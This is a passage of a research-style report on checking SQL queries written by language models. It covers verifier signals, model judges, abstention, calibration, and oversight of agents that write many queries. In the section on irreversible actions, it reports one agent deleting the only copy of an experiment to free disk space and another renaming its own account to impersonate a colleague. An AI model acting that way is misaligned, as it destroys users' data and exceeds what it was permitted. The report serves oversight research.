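The participants often gave the model too little information. Of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor the database's columns. Without the requirements, a model can explain a query or find a suspicious line, but it can't check whether the query does what the user wanted. Some participants left out information deliberately. One feared that the requirements would influence how the model interpreted the query, and others wanted only a hint.

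Participants typically spent 5.5 minutes working out what the task and the query meant, and only 1.3 minutes checking a proposed repair. In 29% of all attempts, including those made without the model, they never reached the checking stage. Most of those who did check traced the query clause by clause or looked at its output. One participant made up a small dataset to expose a query's mistake, and two others said they would have tested their repairs this way if they had had time. Zhong and colleagues' system automates much the same check.

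### The comparison with fabricated facts

None of these studies tested people on both fabricated facts and wrong queries for the same questions, so the evidence for the comparison is indirect. The error rates cannot settle it because Ning and colleagues' participants were repairing queries that were all wrong, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to decide whether each answer was right. People would probably notice fewer wrong queries in everyday work, where most queries are right and nobody has asked them to look for mistakes.

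Fabricated facts are not easy to notice either. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted most of the false answers, and most participants never opened a source. The claim that wrong queries are harder to notice is most convincing for people who see only the answer, because they would find the same number in the source even if they checked it.

For people who can inspect the query, the claim is doubtful. A wrong query contains the mistake, and a plain-language explanation or a small example can make it visible, whereas a fabricated birthday comes with no working to check. But the person has to know what the query should do and take the time to check it. The four people who counted Adams as Adam made that mistake even though they had the question, a hint and the query in front of them.

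## Automatic checks on a query when no correct answer is known

Someone who asks for the shop's March revenue has no reference query, so the equivalence checks used on benchmarks can't be applied. A verifier has to work from the question, the schema, the query and its result. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right queries it rejects. A useful verifier has to keep both low, because rejecting every query brings the first to zero and accepting every query brings the second to zero.

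Many checks produce a score, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold for accepting a query. Researchers compare these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right queries score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right query scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

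*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared the common signals of correctness on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o mini wrote eight queries for each question, and the study scored the most frequent one, which matched the reference result 45.1% of the time.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The tables and columns resemble the question | 0.553 |
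| Several attempts return the same result | 0.613 |
| Several attempts produce the same SQL text | 0.675 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together | 0.822 |

Richardson's summary puts the cheap signals at about 0.61 to 0.68, but the top two rows fall below that range.

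### Whether the query runs

Checking whether a query runs was no better than chance in Richardson's test, because wrong queries usually run too. An empty result can be a better sign that a query is wrong. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a commercial system's checks on answers by GPT-5.1. In two runs on BIRD, only 6.5% and 3.2% of the answers with an empty result were right. On Spider, 73.0% of such answers were right, possibly because its databases are small and some questions match nothing in them. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that makes the system, though many of their results are unfavourable to it.

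Fixed rules can test more than whether a query runs. The system in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* checks whether the query applied the filters that a semantic layer requires, covered the right period and returned possible values. Its rules rejected none of 140 correct queries. However, 14 of the 86 answers that passed on one set of questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed on another. A check for required filters would catch the shop's missing status filter only if the definition of revenue included that filter.

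Automatic checks catch a larger share of errors that testers plant than of errors a model makes on its own. Venkat and Anjali altered right answers in eight ways, 60 times each. The system they tested withheld every answer with an invented table, a bad join, a placeholder code such as −1 treated as a real value, or a number that appeared in no result. It withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with the other four kinds of error, which a model had to detect. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 itself gave on BIRD, along with 35.7% of the right ones.

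### Agreement among repeated attempts

A model that is unsure how to write a query may write it differently each time. Venkat and Anjali measure this with five attempts:

agreement = attempts that return the same result as the answer shown / all attempts

If four attempts at the March question return 550 and one returns 500, the wrong answer, 550, gets 80% agreement because the model usually makes the same mistake. Richardson found that agreement works worst on simple queries, where the attempts often all return the same wrong answer.

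Agreement did better in Venkat and Anjali's tests, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Much of the difference from Richardson's results seems to come from what counts as a correct answer. Venkat and Anjali's main figures rely on GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, and it accepts harmless differences such as 0.83 instead of 83%. When they required the same result as the reference query, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69.

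They also compared GPT-5.1's answers on Spider with one answer per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 was right on 92.6% of all questions but on only 81.0% of those where the two disagreed. Adding this comparison raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first, whereas further attempts by the same model probably will. Five attempts also use about five times as many tokens as one.

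### The model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. Averaging these probabilities over a query gives a confidence score that requires no further attempts. In Richardson's test, this score did about as well as agreement on the SQL text.

It is much less useful for finding which part of a query is wrong. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (2025) tested this on queries written by a small SQL model and found that the probabilities were close to chance at locating errors. A classifier trained for the task did far better, especially on databases it had seen in training. The shop's missing status filter would be particularly hard to locate because the mistake is a missing line, and every word that is present is normal in a revenue query.

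### A model as judge

A judge is a model that is given the question, any notes on the data, the schema and the query, and assesses whether the query is right. Unlike agreement, a judge can catch a mistake that the first model makes every time. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o as a judge did much better than agreement on questions involving ratios and percentages (an AUROC of 0.813 against 0.716), but slightly worse on queries that group rows.

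Notes on what the data mean helped more than the schema did. One judge scored 0.692 with only the question and the SQL, 0.688 with the schema added, and 0.724 with both the schema and the notes. This fits the evidence that schemas leave out much of what a query depends on.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often made different mistakes, so the pair did better than either alone. Richardson also trained smaller models as judges. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 without special training.

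Venkat and Anjali's results are less favourable to judges, which did not always outperform agreement between repeated answers. Their system's built-in judge, which lists faults in an answer, scored only 0.58 to 0.63. GPT-5.1, asked directly how likely its own answer was to be right, scored 0.69 to 0.81. Averaging that probability with agreement gave 0.77 to 0.84. But under the stricter standard of matching the reference result, the judge ranked answers less well than agreement in every test, and adding it to agreement helped only slightly.

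*NL2SQL-BUGs*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on which mistakes a judge misses. They collected 1,019 right and 999 wrong queries, after removing faulty reference queries from the BIRD questions they used. Six models classified an average of 75.16% of the queries correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the best score, 76.81%, but GPT-4o accepted 15% of the wrong queries and rejected 32% of the right ones, while Gemini accepted 33% and rejected 14%.

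The models also had to name each mistake. Three of the benchmark's error types correspond to the shop's three wrong queries.

| Mistake in the shop query | Error type | Share the six models named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No status filter | Missing explicit condition | 36–71% |
| Shipping date | Wrong column | 19–33% |
| Join to the items table | Unnecessary table | 14–38% |

The status filter is an explicit condition because the user said "completed". If the user had asked only for revenue and the shop's policy was to exclude cancelled orders, the condition would be implicit. The models correctly named only 0% to 14% of missing implicit conditions.

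A judge's error rates depend heavily on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 86% of the wrong queries in NL2SQL-BUGs. When Gong and colleagues asked the same model whether queries from four text-to-SQL systems were right, it caught between 8% and 43% of the wrong ones. The two tests used different prompts, and in the second the model was judging queries it had written itself, which may have made it more likely to accept wrong ones.

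The SQLens system combines the model's opinion of a query with evidence from the database, such as a condition that matches no rows or a join that uses more tables than necessary. No single sign is reliable, so a statistical method looks at how the signs agree and conflict to estimate how much weight to give each, without an answer key. On queries from the system MAC-SQL, this raised the share of errors caught from 8% to 45%, although 37% of the queries it flagged were correct.

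These clues also help a model repair queries. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed queries generated from a simple prompt, it fixed 22 and broke 21 without the clues. With SQLens, it fixed 66 and broke 16.

### Translating the query back into plain language

Alrashed and colleagues at Google tested a check they call round-trip critique. A model translates the SQL query into an ordinary question without seeing what the user asked. In a separate step, the model compares this question with the user's and scores the match from 1 to 5. The query passes if it scores 4 or 5.

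For the shop query without the status filter, the two questions would look roughly like this:

- **From the user:** What was the revenue from completed orders placed in March?
- **From the SQL:** What was the total amount of all orders placed in March 2026?

The word "completed" appears only in the user's question, so the match should get a low score. If the model's input included the user's question during translation, the model might add the missing word and hide the mistake.

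The unnecessary join would probably be harder to catch. A natural translation of that query is "the total amount of completed orders placed in March", which matches the user's question but omits the fact that the query counts order 2 twice.

### Running the query on invented data

Alrashed and colleagues' other check works like a software test. A model reads the question and the schema and invents a small database. For the March question, it might contain these orders:

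| Status | Amount | Ordered on |
|---|---|---|
| completed | 40 | 4 March |
| cancelled | 15 | 9 March |
| completed | 25 | 2 April |

The model then answers the question by reading the table. Only the first order qualifies, so the model answers 40. The query without the status filter returns 55 on the same data, so the check rejects it. The model can also choose an answer first and then invent data that make it true.

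The expected answer comes from the user's question, so the check needs no reference query. It relies on the model being better at reading an answer from three rows than at writing correct SQL. The data must also expose the mistake, so in this example they must include a cancelled order. The researchers therefore have the model invent several databases and encourage it to include awkward cases such as duplicates and missing values.

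The invented data can also make the check reject a correct query. In one case, the model used −1 for superheroes whose height was unknown, so a correct query for the average height included those values. In other cases, the model gave an identification number as the expected answer, but the query returned a name.

### How often the Google checks fail

Alrashed and colleagues compared the two checks with a direct critique, in which the model judges the query. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for all three methods, on questions from BIRD, Spider and the smaller KaggleDBQA benchmark. For each question they tested the reference query and a query from a strong text-to-SQL system, whose queries were wrong 27% of the time by execution accuracy.

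| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Translation back into words | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Invented data | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| At least one must accept | 91.4% | 1.2% |

Requiring all three checks to accept a query stops nearly two-thirds of the wrong queries but rejects about a third of the right ones. If the checks failed independently, only 30% of the wrong queries would pass all three (0.775 × 0.658 × 0.595). Just over a third pass, so the checks tend to miss some of the same mistakes.

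The researchers examined ten wrong queries that had passed both the translation check and the invented-data check. Typical faults were a missing column in the result and a condition that was too loose. The missing status filter in the shop example also makes a condition too loose, so that example may make both checks look more dependable than they are. The researchers also examined ten correct queries that at least one check had rejected. Many of these used an unusual method or added a harmless clean-up step.

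The better checks are also slow. A direct critique took 8 seconds, the translation check 41 and the invented-data check 51. Combining the checks took more than 90 seconds. That is a long wait for someone exploring data, but it matters less for a monthly report.

### What wrong reference queries did to these rates

The rates above were calculated as if every reference query were correct. The check with invented data rejected 1,067 of these queries, and Alrashed and colleagues examined a sample of 90 by hand to see whether the check had wrongly rejected them.

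| What the check did | Reference queries | Sampled | Faulty in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the reference query, accepted the generated one | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |

They estimate from these counts that about 674 of the 1,067 were faulty (99% confidence interval: 359 to 910). One question asked how many acres had burned in North Carolina, but the reference query looked up New York. Another query counted the cities in a Virginia county. It gave the right answer for Orange County, but for Loudoun County it would have given 36 instead of 16, because it counted repeated names. The faulty cases also include ambiguous questions.

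The estimated false rejection rate of the check with invented data then fell from 16.9% to about 4% (interval 1.8% to 8.6%). The false acceptance rate fell from 59.5% to about 41% (interval 32.5% to 49.8%), because some generated queries had been marked wrong only for disagreeing with a faulty reference. The 41% is less certain because the audit examined the reference queries, and the generated query may also be wrong. The check still seems to reject few good queries but accept roughly four in ten bad ones.

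The paper's summary attributes over two-thirds of "generator failures" to faulty benchmark labels. The audit does not support this, because it sampled reference queries that the check had already rejected, and faults should be unusually common among those.

*TraceSQL* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar problem. Two specialised verifiers accepted only 60% and 63% of BIRD's 1,534 reference queries. Some of the rejections were probably justified, because audits of BIRD have found many faults. If 27% of the reference queries are faulty, in line with one of those audits, the verifiers still wrongly rejected at least 13% and 10% of the whole set, respectively.

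### When abstaining pays

A system can show an answer only if a verifier accepts the query, and abstain otherwise. Alrashed and colleagues measured how this changes what users receive. The table applies their results to 1,000 questions, of which the text-to-SQL system gets 270 wrong without the verifier.

| Checks that must accept | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
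| None | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 684 | 211 | 105 |
| Direct critique and invented data | 547 | 128 | 325 |
| All three | 492 | 100 | 408 |

Using all three checks stops 170 wrong answers and withholds 238 right ones. Coverage falls to 59%, and the share of answers that are right rises from 73% to 83%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit, where X is the penalty for a wrong answer and an abstention scores zero:

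utility = (right answers − X × wrong answers) / all questions

At a penalty of 1, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. The system scores (730 − 270)/1,000 = 0.46 without checks and (492 − 100)/1,000 = 0.39 with all three, so the checks lower the score. At a penalty of 2, it scores 0.19 without checks and 0.29 with them, so the checks raise the score. The two scores are equal at a penalty of 238/170, or 1.4, because the checks lose 238 right answers and stop 170 wrong ones.

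Direct critique alone stops 59 wrong answers and only 46 right ones, so it already improves the score at a penalty of 1, bringing it to 0.47. It accepts most errors but rarely rejects a right answer. Adding the translation to the other two checks improves the score only when the penalty is above about 2.

If a wrong answer does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system with all three checks scores below zero. Answering nothing, or having a person review every query, would then be better.

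*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of scoring on a harder task, in which half of the questions had no answer in the database or needed something SQL can't do. A system earned a point for a right answer or for declining an unanswerable question, and nothing for declining an answerable one. Declining every question therefore scored 50%. With a penalty of 10 points for each wrong answer, only two of the 56 combinations of system and dataset beat that score.

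A strict check can remove most of the right answers along with the mistakes. One system was tested on questions about flights, 476 of them answerable and 476 not. Its scores imply that it made 87 mistakes and gave at least 370 right answers. With an error detector added, it made 3 mistakes but gave only about 45 right answers. Alrashed and colleagues used the same detector for their direct critique, where it rejected just 6.2% of right queries, so a verifier's false rejection rate can vary greatly with the model and dataset.

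### Confidence scores that work as probabilities

The rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for answers from memory also applies to queries. With a penalty of X for a wrong answer, an answer is worth showing when its probability of being right is above X/(1 + X), which is 50% at a penalty of 1, 67% at 2 and 91% at 10. The rule works only if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored 80% are right.

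Scores often don't match the share of answers that are right. In Venkat and Anjali's first run on BIRD, the system they tested had original scores between 0.7 and 0.8 for one group of answers, but only 36.5% of those answers were right. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o judged each query with a yes or no, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was off by an average of 32 percentage points. Richardson reduced the gap to 3 points by combining GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and using questions with known answers to adjust the result.

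A well-calibrated system may still answer few questions. When Richardson combined all the signals and set a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. With agreement on the SQL text alone, no threshold met the target. The model writing the queries was weak, so a better one should let the system answer more questions at the same error rate.

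Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, trained a separate program to decide from the model's uncertainty when to abstain. The program was more likely to catch questions unrelated to the database than wrong queries for sensible questions. A system may therefore get better at refusing unrelated questions while still reporting wrong figures, such as 550 for March.

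### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the confidence threshold so that wrong answers stay below a stated share of all questions. The developer first collects questions with known answers, called the calibration set. The method then picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (calibration questions + 1) ≤ permitted risk

With 254 calibration questions and a permitted risk of 10%, the system may show at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/255 is 9.8%. On average, the risk on new questions then stays within 10%, provided they come from the same source as the calibration questions. Abstentions count as harmless, so the error rate among the answers shown can be higher than 10%.

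The guarantee depends on how accurately the labels identify wrong answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this on 508 reworded questions from Spider. Their confidence score was the share of 50 attempts that gave the most common result. They calibrated it with the usual single-database test and then measured the risk under stricter standards.

| How the researchers identified wrong answers | Risk, XiYan-32B | Risk, Kwai-32B |
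|---|---|---|
| One test database per schema | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| A suite of many test databases | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The top two rows average three runs, while the experts judged only one run. By the experts' standard, a system with a nominal risk of 10% answered 17% to 20% of all questions wrongly. The larger test suite could not replace the experts, who judged that 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong and that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The experts also found many of the reference queries faulty, which would cause errors in any test that relies on them, however many databases it uses.

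*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies a related method earlier, while the model is choosing tables and columns. The method aims to detect, with a stated probability, the points where the model is about to choose wrongly. For the shop, it could flag the choice between ordered_on and shipped_on before the query is written, but a guarantee about columns would not cover a missing filter.

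### Asking the user to clarify

Abstaining makes little sense when the system could answer after asking the user one more question. Of the 90 reference queries that Alrashed and colleagues examined, 19 were for ambiguous questions. They argue that an ambiguous question, unlike one for which the data are missing, can be answered once the user explains what it means. They suggest that systems either answer every plausible reading or ask which one the user wants.

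The checks can help a system decide which clarifying question to ask. If the user had asked only for March revenue, some attempts might return 500 and others 550. Agreement would be low, and comparing the queries would show that they differ only in the status filter. The system could then ask whether cancelled orders count, which someone at the shop can answer without reading SQL.

Comparing several attempts at a query reveals an error only if the attempts differ. Venkat and Anjali describe a system that was asked how much water an organisation had used and reported the weight of stored products containing water. In such a case, checks on the tables, the join and the numbers can all pass, and the attempts will agree if they all make the same choice. The system gave a different kind of answer only after an expert defined "usage" as what the organisation issued from its stores.

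Lee and colleagues left clarification out of their benchmark, and Alrashed and colleagues proposed it but did not test it. It is therefore unknown how many of the 238 right answers withheld in the example would be recovered by asking the user a short question.

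## Overseeing agents that write their own queries

Suppose the owner of the invented shop asks an agent for a full monthly report instead of a single figure. The agent might need 20 database queries to cover sales, refunds, stock and deliveries, and the owner reads only the finished report. An error rate that seems tolerable for one question can then put a mistake in most reports.

### How silent errors add up

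If each of the 20 queries is wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong query is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The error rate per query would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring this chance down to 10%. At an error rate of 15%, roughly the rate reported for the best general-purpose models on BIRD, the chance would be 96%, though a routine report may need easier queries than BIRD's.

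Errors in the same run are unlikely to be independent. An agent that mistakes `shipped_on` for the order date in one query will probably do so again in the next. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in agents that calculate permitted visit dates in a clinical trial. An agent that picks the wrong Day 1 also gets every later visit wrong.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in software and computer-use tasks. A step was wrong 3.0–5.3% of the time after a correct step and 40.4–58.1% of the time after a wrong one. This may be partly because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Mistakes already in the agent's record may also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that about 20% of failures on GAIA and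 48% on another agent benchmark, ALFWorld, resemble it.

The next table compares three assumptions. In every row, 5% of queries are wrong overall, so a run of 20 has one wrong query on average.

| How errors are related | Runs with at least one wrong query | Average number wrong in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Half of the queries that follow a wrong one are also wrong | 43% | 2.3 |
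| One misunderstanding makes every query wrong | 5% | 20 |

When errors cluster in the same runs, more reports are free of errors, but the bad ones contain more of them. Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. If the owner checks one random query from an affected run, it will be wrong about 8% of the time if errors are independent, and every time if one misunderstanding affects all 20 queries. The owner would still have to recognise the mistake.

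The calculation assumes that the report needs every query. This assumption fits a refund total from a single query better than web searches, which an agent can retry.

### Errors that the agent corrects later

An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs a share r of its wrong queries, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))²⁰

*ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps in two tests of tool use. At that rate, the 64% would fall only to 56%. To bring it down to 10%, the agent would have to correct about nine in ten of its wrong queries.

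Rahman and colleagues, whose data include frontier models, found that agents recovered, meaning they still solved the task, in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never detected the mistake. Agents recovered more often in software tasks, where the environment gives detailed feedback, but a silent error produces no such feedback.

The record often contains evidence of the error anyway. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The shop's report might similarly list completed March orders of 200 and 300 next to a revenue of 550. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent used such evidence and succeeded, so the 88% is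 not a general rate at which agents ignore it.

In the failed searches that Liang and colleagues collected, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error, or 45.4% of all calls. An auditor that caught the error as it happened could prevent many of those calls. But it would still need to check late in the run, because 45.9% of the decisive errors came in the final third and 16.9% were in the final answer itself.

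Wang and colleagues place errors much earlier, at a median of 18% of the way through, partly because they looked for the first deviation that led to the failure, whereas Liang and colleagues looked for the decision that established it. An overseer can step in with the least effort at the first deviation, but it may look harmless at the time.

### What a checker can test

The automatic checks on SQL depend on the query being formal and repeatable. A web search offers much less to test.

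| | Database agent | Web-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A formal query | Words that a search program interprets |
| Repeating it | Gives the same result if the data have not changed | May give different pages or a different ranking |
| Testing it without the right answer | Run it on a small invented database | No equivalent test |
| What the record needs | The query and the state of the data | The search, the results and the pages as the agent saw them |

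Liang and colleagues point out that the open web has no equivalent of a software test, because whether a step was right depends on a chain of evidence from pages that can change. They therefore gave their auditors a saved record and no web access. An auditor can use the record to check whether the answer meets every condition in the question and whether a page supports a claim. It can also flag that the agent may never have looked for the decisive page, but it cannot search for that page.

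The web's one advantage is that another page may contradict a false one.

### How well models audit failed searches

Liang and colleagues asked models to find the decisive step in each of 1,243 failed runs, choose its cause from a list of six, and write a repair that met requirements set by human annotators. The strongest baseline, which was also the simplest, had GPT-5.5 read the whole record once. Their own method, SearchAuditor, runs three audits in parallel. One reads the record without a set procedure, one works back from the conditions in the question, and one moves forward through the agent's decisions. The model then compares the three reports with the original messages and decides.

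| GPT-5.5 as auditor | Single reading | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Found the decisive step, within the range annotators allowed | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| Named the cause | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Did both | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Did both and wrote an adequate repair | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Time per run | 38.5 seconds | 214.1 seconds |
| Model calls per run | 1 | about 5 |

When the diagnosis was right, more than 80% of the repairs were adequate, so the hard part is the diagnosis. SearchAuditor's final score also depended on the model. It was 24.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reading the record step by step took 326 seconds, longer than SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5, and scored only 21.5%.

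An imperfect audit can still be useful. The agent Kimi K2.6 answered 34.0% of a separate set of questions correctly. The researchers then resumed its failed runs from the step where the auditor located the error.

| What happened to the failed runs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% |
| Started again from the question | 40.0% |
| Resumed with a general hint to reconsider | 37.6% |
| Resumed with a repair from a single reading | 36.7% |
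| Resumed with SearchAuditor's repair | 45.1% |

The weaker audit did worse than starting again. Liang and colleagues think this is because a resumed run keeps its earlier flawed reasoning, and inaccurate advice does not correct it.

In all these tests the auditor already knew that the run had failed, which the shop owner would not know. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a run's answer was wrong. GPT-5 did best with 70.6% accuracy, but calling every run wrong would have scored 64%, since 443 of the 693 runs were wrong. The researchers had removed the runs on which four models agreed, so ordinary runs should be easier to judge.

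### Finding the faulty step in other kinds of run

Tests on other agents give broadly similar results for locating an error. The table shows the best score for naming the exact step.

| Study | Runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Web searches | 44.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions and tool-use tasks | 41.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, frontier models | Computer use | 32.3% |
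| Rahman and colleagues, frontier models | Software | 26.8% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a method that first maps how each step used information from earlier ones. The method found the exact step in 52.7% of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, but in only 17.2% of the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps. On another benchmark, whose developers had planted the errors, it found 80.3% of them. As with query verifiers, success on planted errors is a poor guide to success on natural ones.

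Mistakes in tool calls, such as missing calls and wrong arguments, seem especially hard to locate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, five proprietary models found the faulty step in only 11.6% of runs with these mistakes on average, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. The models found 34.6% of retrieval errors, which include badly formulated searches.

People do not always agree on the faulty step either. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially chose the same step in 77.9% of cases, so a perfect score may not be meaningful.

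Specialized training may help more than using a larger general model. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier on human labels, and it located mistakes better than frontier models. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on a test of terminal use rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method requires the agent to do each task several times.

### Keeping the evidence and restating the question

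The easiest practice is to keep each query with its result and the agent's interpretation. For the shop, an entry would contain the SQL, the number 550 and the description "revenue from completed orders placed in March". A reader could then see that the query has no status filter, which the number and description alone would not reveal.

A study of research reports supports keeping source text with the conclusions drawn from it. In one system, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that one model had written for another with extracts from the sources. The share of citations that were accurate rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but with 50 reports this difference could be due to chance. The quality of the reports hardly changed. The experiment did not test wrong queries, and an extract from the wrong source would still look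 sound unless the record also included the search.

The full record of a search is inexpensive to store but takes a long time to read. In Liang and colleagues' study, failed searches averaged 65,100 tokens, about three-quarters of them material returned by tools. An overseer therefore needs a short entry for each result, with the full text available when needed.

The second practice is to show the user a restatement of the query, which should be generated from the query itself. If the agent instead describes what it intended, it may write "completed orders" even though the SQL includes cancelled ones. Fixed grammar rules, like those in SQLucid, can produce the restatement without another model call. Alrashed and colleagues used two model calls to translate the query and compare it with the question.

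Twenty restatements would be tedious to read, so it makes sense to show only those behind the report's main figures. For a web search, the equivalent is a sentence naming the person, place, period and measure that the answer describes. This sentence can reveal that a figure covers only crude oil when the user wanted all imports, but it can't reveal that the page itself is false.

### Checking every query

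A separate checker can read the queries that the owner does not. Alrashed and colleagues recommend using a copy of the model that has not seen the agent's reasoning, because a model that has just explained why a query is right may overlook its own mistake. This is plausible, given how often one error follows another, but their experiments did not compare such a checker with one that had seen the reasoning.

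The checker still needs the user's question, the schema and the shop's definitions. Reasoning hidden from the checker should still be visible to anyone diagnosing a failed run. Liang and colleagues used only agents whose reasoning was visible, because a detailed audit depends on it.

False alarms accumulate over many queries, just as errors do. The table applies Alrashed and colleagues' measured rates to ten monthly reports with 200 queries, 10 of them wrong. It assumes that errors are independent and that someone corrects every wrong query the checker flags.

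| Check on every query | Wrong queries flagged, of 10 | Right queries flagged, of 190 | Reports that still contain a wrong query | Extra model calls per report | Extra time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 2 | 12 | 55% | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Translation back into words | 3 | 30 | 49% | 40 | 14 minutes |
| Invented data | 4 | 32 | 45% | 40 | 17 minutes |
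| All three must accept | 6 | 62 | 31% | 100 | 34 minutes |

The times of 8, 41 and 51 seconds per query assume that the checks run one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of calls. A direct critique uses about 1,300 tokens, and a check with invented data uses at least 17,000.

Sending every disagreement to a person therefore takes a lot of that person's time. With all three checks, the owner would review 68 queries over ten reports to find 6 mistakes, and might well start approving them without much thought. The check with invented data looks much better after the correction for faulty reference queries. It would then flag about 6 wrong queries and 8 right ones, which is a reasonable number to review.

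Someone who knows the shop's rules, such as its accountant, should review the queries, even if an analyst reads SQL better. Alrashed and colleagues also suggest telling the user when a check fails, so that the user can rephrase the request. Rephrasing takes the user time, and it may not help when the question was clear and the model wrote a bad query.

A monthly report also needs less repeated checking than a series of one-off questions. Once someone has checked its 20 queries, the shop can save them, change only the dates each month, and check them again only when the database or a definition changes.

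### Actions that cannot be undone

If a faulty query puts a wrong figure in a report, the figure can be corrected next month, but if the agent uses the same query to decide which customers receive a refund, the money may not be recoverable.

Passing a test does not show that a run was safe. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its test, so the benchmark counted the run as a success.

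Restoring the agent to an earlier state often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. They estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

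The evidence therefore favours strict checks on the few steps that matter most. The owner can give the agent a read-only database account and require approval for anything that changes data, sends a message or moves money. The checks also have to cover the queries behind each action, because a correctly executed refund can go to the wrong customers if the query returned the wrong list.

If three of the 20 queries feed into a refund, running all three verifiers on them takes about five minutes and produces one false alarm on average. A person then has to approve the payment, which delays it and prevents the agent from working unattended. That seems reasonable for payments but would be hard to justify for a draft chart.

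### Whether the checker shares the agent's mistakes

The main objection is that a checker built on the same model may misunderstand the question in the same way. Its approval would then increase confidence without providing much evidence.

Research on models as judges supports the objection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

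effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

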